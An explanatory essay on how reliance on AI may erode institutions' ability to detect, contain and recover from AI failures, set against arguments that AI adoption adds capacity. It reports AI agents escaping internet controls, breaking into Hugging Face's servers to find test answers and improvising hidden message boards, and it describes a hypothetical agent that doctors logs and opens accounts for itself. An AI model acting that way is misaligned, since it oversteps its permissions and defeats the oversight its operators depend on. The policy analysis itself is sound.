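# Losing the institutional competence needed to respond to AI failures

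## What it takes to respond when an AI system fails

Governments and companies are giving AI systems work that their own staff used to do, such as running computer networks, repairing software and monitoring other AI systems. If one of those systems misbehaved dangerously, the organisations that rely on it would have to notice, find out why, stop it and carry on without it. Some governments that handed technical work to contractors later found that they could no longer judge the work or take it back. Heavy reliance on AI might leave institutions in the same position when an early, survivable incident calls for a response.

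### Warning shots, rogue AI and loss of control

In July 2026, during internal security tests, AI models at OpenAI got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the test answers, and no person directed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". So does *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

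A warning shot here means an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but limited enough to leave time to act on it. Other sources define the term differently. A definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by raising concern. An older forum discussion, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, requires the event to change the attitudes of a substantial share of governments and researchers. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that this kind of definition is circular, since it says only that people will be convinced by whatever convinces them. The definition used here avoids that problem because an incident can leave time to act even if people waste it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives reasons to think they might. COVID-19 caused between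 15 and 35 million excess deaths but led to surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic. The post argues that an event will produce effective action only if it comes early enough, people attribute it to AI, and a workable policy is already available.

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its operators did not choose and acts outside their control. The word "rogue" suggests rebellion, and Scientific American reported that experts found it misleading for the July incident. "Was this really running amok? No," said Alan Woodward, one of the experts. But a rogue AI's aims need not be exotic. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an entity that sets its own goals, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals". OpenAI's agents were still trying to pass a test that people had set them, but nobody had chosen their intermediate aim of getting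 into another company's servers.

Whether a failing AI system works against the response matters more to responders than its motive, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes failures on that basis. An adversarial system adapts to countermeasures, so responders need a planned series of escalating steps. An automatic circuit-breaker can end an accidental failure, such as a feedback loop among several automated systems, by breaking the connection between them.

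Loss of control is a worse outcome than a single rogue act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and distinguishes these cases from the unintended behaviour of present systems. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets a lower bar, applying the term when the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. Its warning levels run from 0 (normal operation) through 2 (isolated incidents in live use) to 5 (corrective measures no longer work). *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and quotes a policy practitioner who calls it "poorly defined to date".

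All of these definitions depend partly on who is trying to regain control. A team that holds the passwords and knows the network might take an hour to shut down a system that another team could not shut down at all. Reliance on AI can also cause the loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, and Gruetzemacher's accidental routes to losing control include a society becoming so dependent on AI that it loses the skills to manage without it.

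Ordinary failures are far more common than rogue AI. For example, a cloud outage might take an AI service down for an afternoon, or a faulty model might refuse benefits to people entitled to them. In an outage, staff need a way to keep working without the service, while fixing the benefits error requires someone to spot the pattern, trace its cause and correct it. An organisation that handles such failures well has practised part of what it would need to respond to a rogue AI, but not how to deal with a system that tampers with the evidence or reacts to being investigated.

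### Six tasks and one invented incident

Incident response is an established practice in computer security. *Incident Response*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides it into detecting, responding and recovering, and treats preparation separately. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) give US civilian agencies a standard procedure. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, such procedures work less well for AI incidents because they assume that a system behaves the same way each time, that engineers can patch the flaw, and that the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs.

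Dividing the response more finely, into six tasks, makes it easier to see where an organisation could fall short. The table lists the main needs of each task.

| Task | Knowledge | People | Authority | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | What normal activity looks like | Staff who can read an alert at any hour | Access to the AI system's activity records | Logs that the system cannot alter |
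| Find its cause | How the system, its permissions and the network fit together | Investigators, including AI specialists | A right to the supplier's records | Preserved evidence and independent tools for analysis |
| Decide | The likely cost of stopping and of waiting | An official who can weigh technical advice | Legal power to halt the service | Communications that the system does not run |
| Contain it | Every account, key and machine within the system's reach | Administrators who can work by hand | Power to cut connections, including the supplier's | Master credentials stored out of the system's reach |
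| Keep working without it | Manual procedures, and which services come first | Enough trained staff for a reduced service | Permission to suspend deadlines | A fallback that staff have tested |
| Repair or replace it | What a sound configuration looks like | Engineers, and buyers who can test a product | Budget and contract rights | Clean backups and a usable alternative |

Suppose an agency issuing driving licences has bought an AI agent to manage its network. The agent opens and closes staff accounts, installs security updates and checks the logs for signs of trouble. For several weeks it has also been altering those logs and opening accounts for itself.

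The agency finds out by luck, when a clerk checking software licences against the staff list comes across eleven accounts that belong to nobody. The logs and the monitoring tools that draw on them show nothing, but the clerk happens to be using a list that the agent could not edit. According to Futurism, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment "against an active investigation by the company". That finding applies only if the company has the staff to investigate and a reason to start.

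Three explanations fit the eleven accounts. An intruder may have stolen the agent's credentials. Someone may have told the agent to keep the logs short and guarantee its own access, and it followed those instructions too literally. Or the agent may be pursuing an aim of its own, in which case asking it for an explanation does more harm than good. To determine which explanation is right, the investigators need the supplier's records of the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down, and someone who can interpret those records.

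Hugging Face had to do this work after an AI model attacked it. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. They still could not determine whose model had attacked them.

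The agency must now decide whether to switch the agent off before it knows the cause. Stopping it will halt routine work in every office, while waiting leaves it with administrator rights for another night. The head of IT understands the technology but can't suspend the service. The chief executive, who can, calls the supplier, whose support desk sees nothing unusual. There is little guidance for this decision. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players without agreed triggers argued over what they were facing. Since July OpenAI has adopted a default for its most severe alerts: responders should pause the activity unless they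 can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, responders don't have to prove danger before acting, but they still need to be able to interpret the evidence and have the authority to stop the system.

Closing the eleven accounts would not contain the agent, because it can open another. The administrators have to withdraw its own credentials, change every key it could have copied and cut its link to the supplier, preferably all at once. They also have to find the accounts that the doctored logs do not show. Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralising the threat, and warns that lifting containment too early means starting over. Something similar happened at OpenAI after an outage in an internal service. On 5 July its security team opened an incident, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also wiped a message board that the agents had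 improvised there. The repair was competent, but the team had not yet understood the cause of the problem. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

With the agent off, new employees at the licensing agency cannot log in and nobody is installing security updates. The written procedure describes the network as it was three years ago. This lack of preparation also affects the decision to shut the agent off, because an official who expects the shutdown itself to do serious harm will hesitate to order it. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument about countries, saying that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic containment if they know that essential services can survive it.

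When the supplier offers a corrected version of the agent, somebody at the agency has to judge whether the fault has really been fixed, because the supplier cannot settle that on the agency's behalf. Switching to a rival product may not avoid the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models underpin applications across many sectors, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. It also notes that separately developed models may share weaknesses.

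### How an institution can lose competence while its work still looks good

Institutional competence is what an organisation can do with its own people, routines, records, tools and authority. It differs from the skill of any one employee. The licensing agency may be unable to respond even if it employs a network engineer who could trace the false accounts in a day, because the contract gives her no access to the agent's records or because nobody answers the phone on a Saturday.

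OpenAI's account gives an example of a company that had talented staff and an existing response plan for AI safety incidents but could not use what its own people knew. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

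An agency can lose this kind of competence even if the quality of its work doesn't fall. Its managers see how quickly employees get their accounts and how many machines have the latest updates. Those figures measure the combined work of the agent and the IT staff, and they may well improve after the agency starts using the agent. They do not change when the last administrator who did the job by hand retires, or when the logs move to the supplier's servers. The agency needs this competence only when the agent fails, so managers who want to know whether they still have it must test for it. For instance, they could switch the agent off for a day, or plant a false account and see who notices.

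An organisation can in this way lose the ability to do the work, to judge it, and to replace whoever does it. At the licensing agency, doing the work means running the network by hand, even if slowly. Judging it means being able to tell whether the network is managed well and whether an explanation of the altered logs is true or merely convenient. Replacing the agent means moving to another supplier, or back to human staff, at a cost and speed the agency could accept.

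An organisation can have one of these abilities without the others. A hospital that could never build a scanner may employ physicists who know when one is faulty, and specialists in government purchasing call an organisation with this knowledge a smart buyer. An agency might judge its AI agent well but be unable to replace it, because every other system it owns connects through that supplier. Or it might be free to change suppliers every year but unable to tell whether the new one is better. An organisation that can no longer do the work itself struggles most to contain a failure and keep the service running. One that can no longer judge the work struggles to detect the failure, explain it or make a sound decision, and it may not know that it is struggling.

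### Who would have to respond

No single body has everything listed in the table. The AI company has the model, the records of its reasoning and the means to stop it everywhere at once. The organization running the affected system, such as an agency, a bank or a grid operator, knows what the system is connected to and has to keep the service running. Regulators may be able to demand information or order a halt. Security agencies can compare reports from several victims and judge whether a hostile state is involved.

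In the July incident, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had information the other needed. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI had the model but did not connect it to the attack until 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Each of these bodies can lose competence while the others keep theirs. A skilled AI company is of limited help to a grid operator who has forgotten how to run the control room by hand. Reporting rules alone do not solve this problem. CNAS argues that information shared with government has value only if officials have the expertise to assess it and respond. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, decide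 in advance which agency is responsible for what, and hold regular drills. Even the hotline, which needs very little equipment, requires someone who understands the call and a superior with the authority to act on it that night.

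## The view that reliance on AI destroys the ability to respond

The licensing agency would have had an easier time if its administrators had gone on running part of the network by hand. Some writers on AI risk expect most institutions to give up that kind of practice, and to lose the ability to respond through a series of decisions that each look sensible at the time. Applied to the agency, the argument has six steps:

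1. AI does the work. The agent handles accounts and updates faster and more cheaply than the staff did.
2. Staff stop practising, and juniors never learn. The administrators approve the agent's changes instead of making their own, and the agency has no simple work left to give a trainee.
3. Budgets and posts follow. When an administrator retires, the agency leaves the post empty, because the network runs well without one.
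4. The agency can no longer judge the output. Nobody on the staff can tell a well-run network from a badly run one without relying on the agent's own reports.
5. The agency can no longer credibly refuse the agent or replace it. It has nobody to take over the network and nobody to assess a rival product, and the supplier knows this.
6. A warning shot arrives, and the agency cannot act on it.

At the last step, the agency may still have every legal power it needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its formal authority, and even physical access to the machines, yet still struggle to intervene "because it lacks a workable alternative".

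People can lose the ability to respond to AI failures even if nobody is careless or malicious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, attributes the loss of human abilities to an "accumulation of individually rational choices". The loss can also happen when the AI works well. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, assumes an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once people have set its goals. Even then, someone must decide what the system is for, whether to accept its results and when to stop using it. If AI's mistakes were the only reason to keep skilled people, each better model would weaken the case for keeping them. Yao thinks better models make the loss more likely, because acceptable results encourage people to delegate more.

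### Why supervising may not be enough

A manager might reply that the agency needs to supervise the agent, not do the agent's job. American officials had the same argument about contractors. *Stop Outsourcing Know-How*, an essay in Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers, used the term "decision competence" for what agencies were losing, which is the ability to decide what the problem is, choose an approach and validate the solution. The licensing agency would need that ability to work out which of the three explanations fits the eleven false accounts, choose how to contain the agent, and check the supplier's fix.

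The essay distinguishes between buying capacity, which is extra labour for work the agency understands, and buying capability, which includes the understanding. An agency that buys capability cannot easily keep its own judgement by monitoring the supplier, because engineers develop competence through "doing," not "watching." James Colvard, who spent 30 years in research and development for the US Navy, made a very similar argument in *Savings Can Have a High Price* (Government Executive, 1998). He wanted government employees who could understand a military problem technically, knew who might solve it, and could recognise a valid solution. One of his examples was the airline ValuJet, which had to stop flying after a crash in 1996. It had contracted out all its maintenance and, in Colvard's account, could no longer recognise its own technical problems.

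The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun gave the same reason for keeping some research inside NASA. Without it, he said in 1962, "our own ability to establish standards and to evaluate the proposals" of contractors would fall short. Don DeYoung of the US National Defense University quotes him in Defense Horizons (2009) and calls the government's own scientists its "yardstick". The claim is plausible because reports leave out much of what an experienced person knows. An administrator who has closed thousands of accounts by hand knows roughly how many changes to expect in a normal week, and might find a tidy log suspicious.

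It is harder to say how much work an institution must keep doing. Colvard called this decision critical and difficult, and gave no figure. Keeping up the work is also not enough, because an institution can fail to consult the experts it has. DeYoung describes how contractors building the submarine *Seawolf* chose a titanium alloy for its torpedo-tube doors, and the Navy's programme office approved the choice. The Navy's own laboratory had shown years earlier that such alloys could crack in seawater, but nobody asked its experts until a part made of the same metal happened to break during construction.

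### From enfeeblement to gradual disempowerment

Writers on AI have applied similar reasoning to whole societies. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much work to machines that they lose the knowledge needed to maintain their own civilisation. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes his description of such people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists enfeeblement and unsafe races to develop AI among the hazardous social conditions that raise the risk of catastrophe.

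Rousse thinks Russell's account puts too much weight on lost knowledge. If AI systems handle scheduling, management and communication, people may also get out of practice at making requests and promises, repairing breakdowns and holding one another to account. An emergency response depends on all of these. The agency could employ several good engineers and still fail because they had never had to organise anything together.

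The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also described an inability to refuse or replace AI in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He imagined a society that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". One problem, he said, is that "you don't have any other options". Eventually people would be unable to reverse the changes.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the argument furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. As AI replaces that labour, governments and companies have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so. Competition alone could cause this, without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable,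 because firms and states that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why skills might disappear early. In what they call "anticipatory disinvestment", firms and workers stop investing in an ability once they expect AI to take it over. A student who expects AI to run networks in five years may not train as a network engineer, and the agency may then have nobody to hire if the agent proves unreliable. Later, oversight boards might still exist but have no real control. People can question a human official, but Kulveit and colleagues expect some AI decisions to be too complex for meaningful human review, or to need more AI to review them. They warn that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

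Their conclusion, that humanity could permanently lose its influence, is much stronger than the claim about incidents. A society could remain firmly under human control and still have a licensing agency that cannot deal with a rogue agent. The argument about warning shots therefore requires only that particular institutions lose particular abilities before an incident that calls for them.

### Crises that use up the capacity to prevent the next one

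One might hope that a few early incidents would push institutions to rebuild. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that crises can have the opposite effect. Each visible emergency uses up money, investigators and expert analysts. Managers move the people who work on prevention into emergency response, or those people leave because constant interruptions make their work impossible. The institution gets better at reacting to familiar crises and worse at understanding the next one. Sahoo calls this a "capacity cascade" and models it with an equation:

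Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

Here C is an institution's capacity to contest and change the decisions of AI systems, and D is the share of decisions that it delegates to them. U is 1 in a year when the remaining capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the yearly loss from delegation, δ, at 8% and the loss from disuse, α, at 9%, so an institution that delegated every decision and left its remaining capacity unused would lose 17% of its capacity a year. Falling capacity also leads to more delegation, which speeds up the loss. In the main simulation, capacity drops below the threshold where rebuilding costs more than the institution is willing to spend after 15 to 20 years. With other values of δ and α, this takes 8 to 50 years.

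These numbers illustrate the idea but do little to support it. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, and changing δ and α only alters how quickly it falls. One article Sahoo cites for the rate of skill decay is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Sahoo also finds that inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover with the economy after the financial crisis. That fits the theory, but a smaller budget does not directly measure lost expertise, and AI did not cause the cuts.

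### How good output hides the loss

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) explains why an institution might not notice that it is losing competence. AI produces work that looks as good as what skilled staff used to produce, and managers conclude that it has also replaced the staff's underlying ability. Rohde calls this mistake "capability masking". Competence erodes when managers act on it by freezing recruitment, thinning out teams and relying more on an outside platform. The remaining staff then have more to check and less experience to draw on, while fewer beginners are learning the job.

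Masking works because good output used to be reasonable evidence of competence. The licensing agency's managers may still treat good performance figures as evidence of competence after the AI agent has taken over the work. Yao describes this error as mistaking "output preservation for capacity preservation".

The mistake is harder to correct because its effects are delayed. A hiring freeze saves money right away, but the shortage of experienced staff appears years later, when nobody can trace it to a single decision. By then the people best able to warn about the problem may have retired, and those who remain may have lost some of the knowledge they would need to recognize it.

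Better AI could make this problem worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of a firm deciding how much human skill to keep in reserve. Involving a worker who is slower or less accurate than the AI lowers output today but preserves skill that the firm may need later. The worker is most valuable in cases the AI cannot handle. As the AI improves, those cases become rarer, so the worker gets less practice and the firm is reminded less often why it is paying for the reserve.

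*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a small real-world case involving staff who used RadPlan, an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Staff first spoke of "rusty intuitions" and later noticed a decline in their manual planning and quality checks. One physicist reported sometimes giving in to self-doubt even when disagreeing with the tool. In a group discussion, participants recalled near-misses that they had not previously connected with fading skill. When they discussed a remedy, one participant doubted that it would win support while they were working 15% faster.

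Rohde's paper is a conceptual synthesis and does not measure masking. Part of its case is that AI-written code is unreliable, but the studies supporting this tested models that newer ones have far surpassed. But masking does not depend on poor code, and a model that makes fewer visible mistakes should hide the loss of competence for longer.

### Which steps people have observed

Reliance on AI is already common, but there is less evidence that it destroys the ability to respond. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners described a "seed-corn problem", in which firms sideline junior engineers and later run short of senior ones. One said that employees who hand their core thinking to AI become unable to evaluate what it produces. These are practitioners' own accounts, and the shortage is a forecast. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of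 the research, finds that most studies follow individuals for minutes to weeks and that researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations.

Governments have cut budgets and posts, but mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. *A Call to Revitalize the Engines of Government* (Rostker, 2008) describes how US agencies came to rely on contractors under pressure to shrink, and calls for an end to the "personnel ceilings" that limited how many people they could employ. According to Tillipman and Schooner, the federal cuts of 2025 left some agencies unable to perform basic procurement. Companies have begun to link staffing to AI more directly. Salesforce, for example, said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service.

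Institutions have lost judgement through outsourcing before, as the US Coast Guard did in its Deepwater programme, and the RadPlan users showed early signs of the same loss. These cases fall far short of an entire institution becoming unable to judge or replace its AI. Nobody has yet observed the final step, in which a government or company fails to act on an AI warning shot because its reliance on AI has destroyed its competence. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face both responded, though they have far more AI expertise than a licensing agency.

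That final step is the weakest because it requires the decline to continue uncorrected until a serious incident occurs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual-disempowerment scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses the decline. In particular, they give too little weight to people who notice the decline and organise against it. Even on the radiation team, a physicist introduced a modest countermeasure, a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the tool's output before running it and the closest guess won a coffee.

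The US government has reversed this kind of decline before. By 1958, presidential advisers had concluded that extreme reliance on contracts was damaging government laboratories. In the 1960s the government raised scientists' pay and gave the laboratories more money for research and buildings, and a 1971 Pentagon review found that they had become much better at attracting first-class people. Defenders of the erosion argument can answer that somebody had to notice the damage first, which masking makes less likely. They can also point out that the laboratories had years to recover, while OpenAI and Hugging Face had days to deal with the July incident.

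## The views that AI adds capacity, or that in-house skill is not the limit

Hugging Face coped with those days in July partly because it had an AI model to help with the investigation. Some writers think governments should worry more about having too little AI than about relying on it. Others doubt that a government needs its own AI experts if it can make AI companies use theirs. People in both camps can accept that reliance on AI erodes some skills but deny that it leaves institutions less able to respond to AI failures.

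### The danger of adopting AI too slowly

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is falling so far behind private companies in its use of AI that it may be unable to handle the emergencies AI creates. From 2017 to 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job advertisements but stayed at about 0.25% in the public sector. Vaintrob expects the gap to widen, because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next model. If AI also improves faster each year, an agency that stays two years behind will still fall further behind in what it can do.

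Federal adoption has sped up since then, though unevenly. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. The 11 small agencies among them reported only 60. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

The main argument for using AI in incident response is speed. A rogue agent can open accounts faster than administrators can close them, and if a person has to read every alert, the response can go no faster than that person. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to use AI agents that notice weak signals, simulate scenarios and "launch machine-speed actions" in a crisis. Vaintrob compares not adopting AI with the 2008 financial crisis, which happened partly because regulators' understanding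 had not kept up with the growing complexity of finance.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds people at every decision-making task, could make a state either too powerful or too weak for freedom to survive. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that freedom survives only between a state too weak to keep order and one strong enough to crush dissent. A state that used AGI for surveillance could become a "despotic Leviathan". If companies, criminals and other private groups adopted AGI faster than the state did, the state could become an "absent Leviathan" that still makes the rules but can't enforce them. This second outcome resembles the one in the erosion argument, but here the cause is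 that the government uses too little AI.

More AI does not automatically prevent this. Bullock and colleagues describe a government that used a model to find bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, likewise blames slow progress on rigid hierarchies and excessive risk management more than on lack of interest in AI tools. At the licensing agency, a second AI system might have found the eleven false accounts within an hour, but the head of IT would still have lacked the authority to switch off the agent that opened them.

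### What staff learn from AI, and what they can afford to forget

Supporters of adoption also expect people to learn about AI's failures by using it. Vaintrob thinks gradual adoption is much safer than a late rush, because it gives agencies time to build expertise, test systems step by step and develop safeguards. An agency that waits for a crisis would have to buy more powerful systems in a hurry, perhaps from fewer suppliers. An administrator who has spent a year correcting an AI agent's mistakes should be less inclined to trust its report of what happened.

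One technical reason to expect this kind of learning to matter is that an AI system's performance can vary from site to site. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), her testimony to the US Senate, Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, pointed out that a system developed on one university hospital's patients can perform very differently at another hospital. A buyer therefore can't tell from a supplier's test results how the system will behave in the buyer's own offices, and somebody has to keep testing it there.

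But an agency can adopt a lot of AI without its own staff learning much. If a contractor runs the tests and fixes the faults, the contractor's staff do most of the learning. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies gave details. More than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information about risk management.

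Supporters of adoption can argue that many of the skills that fade should fade. Bullock and colleagues expect civil servants to move from doing tasks to assigning them to AI agents, checking the results and making sure the goals are right. They write that if AI did the work better and more cheaply, good governance would "essentially demand widespread automation". The US Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and Pahlka notes that suspending it would cripple the mail. It would make little sense for the Postal Service to keep thousands of clerks in practice at reading addresses in case the machines failed.

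The post office example works because people can check an address reader without being good at reading bad handwriting. When the machine misreads an address, the letter goes to the wrong house and somebody complains. At the licensing agency, staff would need the same skill that the agent replaces to check its work. Vaintrob cites an analysis of policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, which found that staff often could not do so. The essay also recommends backup systems for catastrophic failures, with qualified staff ready to step in. People who make the erosion argument also want some staff to stay in practice, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The two sides differ over how many people should stay in practice, and over whether agencies should wait to adopt AI until those people are in place.

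### Agencies with little competence to lose

The erosion argument starts with an agency whose administrators can run the network themselves, but Pahlka's experience suggests that many agencies already lack that kind of competence. In the summer of 2020 she worked on the backlog of unemployment claims at a California state department with 5,000 employees. A handful understood parts of its IT systems, but nobody understood how the parts worked together. One claims processor called himself "the new guy" after 17 years because he was still learning the rules. In her Senate testimony, Pahlka said that one in six decisions about eligibility for SNAP, the US food-aid programme, was substantively wrong. Where human work is this poor, AI could add competence even if it also prevented staff from developing some of their own.

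In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), Pahlka explains why she expects government to use too little AI, and why rules meant to make it safe could make matters worse. Under FISMA, a federal law on information security, software teams can choose from about 300 controls. A competent team should pick the ones that fit its system and focus on testing them. But the officials who must approve the software usually can't judge that choice, and each would have to answer for any control left out, so it is safest for them to demand all 300. This adds months or even years to a project and takes time away from testing, which does more for security.

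Pahlka fears the same for AI safeguards. Federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, and she thinks the technology under discussion would be out of date after four months. One health official who had heard that AI was risky tried to stop researchers from using "algorithms" at all, which would have ruled out basic data analysis. She concludes that responsible use of AI will depend on "government's competencies and capacities far more than its rules".

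Her argument is a challenge for anyone who wants to use regulation to prevent the erosion of competence. If a law required every agency to maintain a manual fallback for its AI systems, the requirement would pass through several layers of cautious officials, and an agency might end up signing a certificate every year without having anyone who could run the network by hand. In ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, a podcast interview, she criticises a New York law that, as she describes it, forbids changing a public servant's job because of AI. Such a law could keep administrators employed without giving them any reason to practise working without AI.

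But Pahlka does not think government can do without its own experts. She traces much of its present incompetence to outsourcing, and says that most officials, when asked what they might use AI for, ask their vendors. She told the Senate that using AI to cope with overcomplicated rules would be "very dangerous in the long term" if algorithms ended up dealing with one another while people lost track. She would instead use AI to help simplify the rules until people can understand them again. She agrees with those who warn of erosion about what outsourcing does to an agency, but unlike them, she thinks AI could be part of the solution.

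### Objections to the adoption argument

The most serious objection readers raised to Vaintrob's essay was that a government that depends on AI will hesitate to restrict it. One commenter argued that if Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, a ban would be less likely because government offices use it for almost everything. Another reader answered that a government that uses Office probably also understands its strengths and faults better. Vaintrob had raised the worry about dependence in the essay, and replied that companies would have even more influence over a government that had no AI expertise of its own or bought from only one supplier. That reply answers the objection only if officials can realistically switch, because otherwise understanding the system's faults will not make a shutdown any less disruptive.

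A second criticism was that the essay gave no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than a rapid scale-up. Vaintrob stood by the claim but added no evidence. The claim is plausible, but slow adoption also gives an agency more years to lose its manual skills before an incident.

*The AI Adoption Gap* also suggests that people outside government prepare tools and standby teams of experts in case a crisis forces agencies to adopt AI quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that officials would still have to approve and buy those tools, and teach staff to use them, during the crisis, which might take as long as developing their own. If this is right, it strengthens the case for adopting early and weakens any plan that depends on last-minute outside help.

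Finally, the first commenter doubted that competence was the real obstacle. The commenter thought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, was competently written, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. On this view, governments mainly lack the will to restrict AI, and better-equipped officials would not change that. Vaintrob thinks that a government needs both will and competence, and that it is on course to lack the competence.

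### The case for relying on the companies' experts

If competence is not the main obstacle, a government might do better to secure the right to call on outside experts than to build its own expertise. The people who understand an AI model best work for the company that built it. Officials need access to the model and its records from them, legal authority to give orders, and a plan that settles in advance who does what.

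The first argument for buying expertise is the pay gap. Pahlka told the Senate that OpenAI was recruiting people with $1 million signing bonuses, and that government would probably never match such offers. Some technologists would accept lower pay out of public spirit, but hiring them could easily take nine months or longer. According to Brookings, between the start of 2025 and April 2026 the federal government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

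The licensing agency might need someone to trace a fault inside an AI model only once in several years, and a specialist with so little to do would soon leave or get out of practice. A supplier with hundreds of customers can keep a whole team busy and will see the same fault more than once. AI also changes faster than governments plan, and knowledge of a particular model's quirks goes out of date just as quickly. Agencies begin their budgets a year and a half before the financial year starts, and Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full use.

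These arguments are strongest for specialists who build and study models. Pahlka thinks government mostly needs a different kind of person, who knows the agency's work and can see where an existing model would help. Such people are much easier to find. An agency would also need them to close false accounts and keep the service running. The AI company's engineers can't do that work because they don't know the network.

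It is easy to find cases where governments lack legal powers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wants the British government to have emergency powers over AI companies. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, these would let ministers obtain information from the companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. TIME reported the think tank's warning that Britain does not have the powers it would need, and hiring engineers would not provide them.

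Plans are missing as well. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. An Australian proposal in The Strategist, a policy site, would bring AI companies, outside experts and data-centre operators into the government's existing system for managing crises. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that governments draft agreements in advance, as they already do in arms control and finance, so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch in an emergency.

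Events in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence for this view. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the US law firm Spencer Fane, recounts how the US government used its export-control powers to take one of the most advanced AI models offline, then negotiated its return. Officials did not need to be able to build a model to stop one. But they were improvising with a law meant for something else. An executive order the president had signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary review of new models and, as Spencer Fane notes, ruled out mandatory licensing. The government then missed its own deadline for working out the details.

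An order to a company also works only while the company controls the model. If an agent had copied itself to machines elsewhere, or had left accounts in a customer's network, someone would have to find those copies or accounts.

### When the company's own product has failed

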